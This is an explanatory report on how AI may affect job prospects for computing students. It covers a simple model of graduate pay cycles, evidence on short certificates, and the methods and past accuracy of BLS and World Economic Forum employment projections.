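In this model, students assume that today's pay will last, and each extra $1,000 of pay leads another 1,000 of them to choose the subject, so pay of $100,000 produces a next class of 100,000. Each extra 1,000 graduates lowers pay by $600. If a class of 80,000 earns $112,000, the next class earns $92,800 and the one after that earns $104,300. Each swing is 60% as large as the one before, and pay settles at $100,000. If each extra graduate lowered pay by twice as much, the swings would grow instead.

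AI could lower demand once or keep lowering it. The table's last two columns show these two cases, starting from a settled market with 100,000 graduates. In one, the 160 in the formula falls to 144 and stays there, while in the other it falls by another 16 with every class.

| Class | Pay if demand is steady | Pay if demand falls once | Pay if demand keeps falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $112,000 | $84,000 | $84,000 |
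| Second | $92,800 | $93,600 | $77,600 |
| Third | $104,300 | $87,800 | $65,400 |

If demand falls once, the first class to graduate afterward does worst, because its students chose the subject before the fall. The second class does better because fewer people enrolled, which is the argument for studying computing while others are leaving it. But if demand keeps falling, enrollment never shrinks fast enough to make up for it, and later classes do worse than the first. The first class earns $84,000 in both cases, so a student can't tell from its pay which one is happening.

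Students' expectations can break the pattern. If students knew the formula, they would see that a salary of $112,000 couldn't last, and 100,000 of them would enrol straight away. Real students are probably somewhere between knowing the formula and looking only at the latest starting salary. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), whom the Economic Innovation Group cites, found that engineering students respond to market conditions, but their model assumes that students consider their whole career. A 2025 Federal Reserve note cites similar evidence for other subjects, including a study in which greater demand for a field's graduates led to more degrees in that field.

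The simple model also leaves out competition from workers without four-year degrees. One commentator told The College Fix, a student news site, that computer science graduates may be losing jobs to people with two-year degrees or with work experience and no degree. Employers have so far responded to weaker demand mostly by hiring fewer juniors, not by paying them less, so a student who watches only salaries could miss a slump.

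### Do certificates and short courses help?

A certificate takes weeks or months, so it avoids most of the lag. Someone who noticed the growth in AI security jobs in 2026 could have a certificate in 2027 but wouldn't finish a new degree until around 2030.

Randomised trials of Per Scholas, a US charity, provide some of the best evidence that short technical courses can work. The charity gave adults on low incomes free training in computer support and prepared them for an entry-level certificate. Suitable applicants who were randomly offered a place went on to earn more than those turned away. But the charity also screened applicants carefully and helped them find employers, so the certificate may not explain most of the gain. The trials also took place before chatbots could answer many routine support questions.

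The evidence for certificates in AI and cybersecurity is much weaker. Most of it comes from employer surveys, often run by organisations that sell certificates. Employers' stated preferences don't show how much a certificate improves pay or the chance of being hired.

Comparing the pay of people with and without a certificate doesn't show how much the certificate raises pay, because the two groups differ in other ways. ISC2's best-known certificate, the CISSP, normally requires five years of paid work in security, so its holders would earn more than beginners even if the exam had taught them nothing. New graduates can't get the full certificate, so its holders' salaries don't show what an entry-level course is worth.

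## How reliable are forecasts of which occupations will grow?

A student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 will look for work in 2031, so choosing a subject for its job prospects means relying on a forecast. Official US projections have recently ranked computing occupations in the right order, but some of their growth figures have been badly wrong. They also cover everyone in an occupation rather than beginners alone, and they assume that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past.

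### How the official projections work

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year employment projections every year. The latest, *Employment Projections* (2026), cover 2025 to 2035. The BLS first projects the size of the labour force, then the growth of the economy, the output of each industry and the number of workers each industry will need. Finally, it divides each industry's workers among about 800 occupations.

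AI affects BLS projections mainly at the last step, when economists estimate how each occupation's share of an industry's jobs will change. Suppose an industry has 100,000 workers, of whom 2% are security analysts, and BLS expects it to grow to 110,000. If the analysts' share stays at 2%, the industry will have 2,200 of them. If the economists decide that more cyberattacks will add 0.6 percentage points to the share and that AI tools will subtract 0.2, they project 2,640. In last year's edition, BLS gave these two reasons for its projection for security analysts and described the offset from AI as slight. It expected fewer user support specialists because chatbots can handle most users' problems.

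BLS economists use exposure scores to choose which occupations to research, according to the agency's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*. They then read studies and interview experts, and change an occupation's share only if the evidence is convincing. They are cautious partly because AI can change an occupation's tasks without reducing the number of jobs, as case studies in Machovec, Rieley and Rolen's *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) illustrate. Most of the AI-related changes in the latest projections are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

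The projections assume full employment, which limits what they can show about AI. BLS projects 5.9 million more jobs by 2035 because it expects the labour force to grow and assumes that nearly everyone who wants work will find it. The projections therefore can't be evidence against mass unemployment, although Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) contrasts them with talk of an "AI job apocalypse".

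The second assumption is that technology will advance at its historical pace. BLS says its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. It has no data showing which industries AI would make more productive, so it doesn't try to model a faster scenario.

BLS now also sorts occupations into four levels of AI exposure, from low to very high. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine five existing measures, including the scores by Eloundou and colleagues and Anthropic's observed exposure. The levels only compare occupations with one another, so they wouldn't change if AI became twice as good at every job. Like other exposure scores, they don't forecast employment.

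### The latest figures for five occupations

Most of the figures for 2025 to 2035 come from BLS occupational profiles, including *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* and *Customer Service Representatives*. The data scientist figures are calculated from the growth reported in Fox 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026).

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Projected jobs, 2035 | Change | Openings a year |
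|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | about 276,000 | about 371,000 | +35% | 23,400 (2024–34 edition) |
| Information security analysts | 192,900 | 233,400 | +21% | 14,100 |
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | +10% | 106,100 (with software testers) |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | −5% | 289,500 |
| Computer programmers | 110,800 | 102,700 | −7% | 5,500 (2024–34 edition) |

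BLS counts an opening when an occupation grows or when a worker retires or changes occupations, so a large shrinking occupation can have far more openings than a small growing one. Customer service, for example, has about 20 times as many as information security. Even in information security, growth accounts for only about 4,000 of the 14,100 openings a year.

The number of openings depends on employers replacing people who leave, and many have stopped replacing junior staff. The customer service figures imply that about 304,000 people leave the occupation each year and employers eliminate about 14,000 jobs, which leaves roughly 290,000 openings. But Ubergizmo (2026), citing BLS data, reports that the number of representatives fell by 130,180 in 12 months. If the decline continued at that rate, there would be about 174,000 openings a year, 40% fewer.

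Openings also aren't all for beginners. BLS describes a bachelor's degree plus related work experience as the typical route into information security.

### How earlier projections turned out

The 2022–32 BLS projections, published in 2023, can be compared with employment three years into the decade. The table's third column assumes that employment changes steadily over the decade, although BLS projects only the final year.

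| Occupation | Projected change, 2022–32 | Implied jobs, 2025 | Actual jobs, 2025 | Actual change, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | +35% | 186,700 | about 276,000 | +63% |
| Information security analysts | +32% | 184,900 | 192,900 | +14% |
| Software developers | +26% | 1,717,600 | 1,717,800 | +8% |
| Computer programmers | −11% | 142,400 | 110,800 | −25% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections put the four occupations in the right order, and the figure for developers was off by about 200 people. But programmers lost a quarter of their jobs in three years, while BLS had expected them to lose a ninth over ten years. By 2024, the number of data scientists had already passed the level projected for 2032.

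Some of these errors come from how BLS classifies and counts workers. Data scientists got their own occupational code only in 2018, and some people who would once have been called programmers are probably now counted as developers. The agency's counts also lag behind real changes.

The 2024–34 edition also underestimated how fast some occupations would shrink. BLS projected that the number of programmers would fall by 7,200 in ten years, but its next count was already 10,400 lower. It projected that customer service jobs would decline by 5% over the decade, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025), but 130,180 of them, or 4.8%, were lost in 12 months. But medical secretaries, whom BLS had also flagged as vulnerable to AI, grew in number because of demand for health care, Ubergizmo reports.

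Four occupations over three years are a small test, but research on longer periods supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* cites a study by its coauthor Maxim Massenkoff, which found that official US forecasts usually got the direction right but added little beyond what past trends already predicted. Michael Handel's *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), a BLS article, found little sign that job losses had sped up in occupations that commentators expected AI and robots to eliminate, though its data end before ChatGPT's release.

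BLS has been lowering its forecasts for computing. Its projected growth for developers fell from 26% in the 2022–32 edition to 16% in the 2024–34 edition and 10% in the latest. It now expects fewer developers in 2035 than it forecast three years ago for 2032.

The projection for developers was accurate, but it would still have misled a student. Although total developer employment was almost exactly on track in 2025, payroll records show that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen sharply. BLS doesn't publish projections by age, so graduates couldn't use even a perfect forecast of an occupation to judge whether employers will hire them.

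### What employers expect

For its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,000 large employers, with over 14 million workers in total, how they expected their workforces to change. It estimated that 170 million jobs would appear worldwide by 2030 and 92 million would disappear, a net gain of 78 million.

The Forum got these totals by applying the employers' answers to official data on about 1.2 billion formal jobs. The surveyed companies account for roughly 1% of those jobs, and a multinational's plans may be a poor guide to what a small firm will do. BLS at least starts from surveys designed to represent the whole economy.

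The totals add up expected growth in some roles and expected decline in others. Suppose a bank plans to cut its tellers from 100 to 80 and increase its data analysts from 50 to 70, creating 20 jobs and eliminating 20. These numbers don't show whether any tellers will become analysts, or how many tellers the bank will hire to replace those who leave.

The totals include the effects of population growth, climate policy and changes in trade as well as AI, though news reports often attribute the totals to AI alone. The report attributes about 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones to AI and information processing. Farmworkers have the largest expected gain.

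The Forum's net forecast also changed from a gain of 12 million jobs by 2025, in its 2020 report, to a loss of 14 million by 2027, in its 2023 report. The reports covered different countries and numbers of workers, so employers' expectations may not have changed. Even so, the reversal makes any single total hard to rely on, and no statistical agency counts jobs in a way that could confirm one. The survey is more useful as a record of what large employers say they plan to do.

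### Two confident predictions about AI

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years AI would read scans better than they could. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that US hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. She cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and noted that liability and insurance rules also slow the use of AI. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

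The second prediction came closer. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that October he said this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers. Yet BLS counted 24,000 more developers in 2025 than in 2024. Amodei's forecast was about the task of writing code, and he expected people to keep deciding what the software should do.

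Both cases suggest that forecasts of what AI can do are a poor guide to total employment in an occupation, at least for the first few years. Neither rules out a later decline.

### Why 2026 makes forecasting harder

Most forecasters have been underestimating AI. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September.

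The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, technology will advance far faster than BLS assumes, and the agency's own warning about its methods would apply.

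Many economists argue that employers adopt technology much more slowly than it improves. Paul David showed in 1990 that factories took about four decades to gain much from electric power, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way they worked. Oregon's projections also assume that AI will displace workers more slowly than technologists expect, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*. Only about a quarter of US firms currently report using AI, which gives this view some support.

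Particular jobs can change quickly even when the average changes slowly. Customer service lost nearly as large a share of its jobs in one year as BLS had expected it to lose in ten, though AI may not be the only reason. Spending on AI has also exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July.

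### What this means for a four-year degree

The projections are most useful to students for comparing occupations, and BLS recommends focusing on the direction and relative size of the projected changes. They are more dependable where demand doesn't depend much on AI. BLS expects an ageing population to raise demand for health care, and most of the people who will be old in 2035 are already middle-aged. It projects 41% growth for nurse practitioners, which it attributes to their central role in team-based care. AI could still change how nurses work.

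The projections are harder to apply to computing. A computer science graduate could become a data scientist or a programmer, and the official growth projections for those two jobs are near opposite ends of the range. The projections also don't separate beginners from other workers, a difference that may matter more than differences between occupations.

Some of the uncertainty will shrink while a student is earning a degree. BLS will publish its next projections in 2027, and a student who starts that autumn should see several more editions before graduating. By then it should also be clear whether the AI Futures Project's predictions for 2027 were right.
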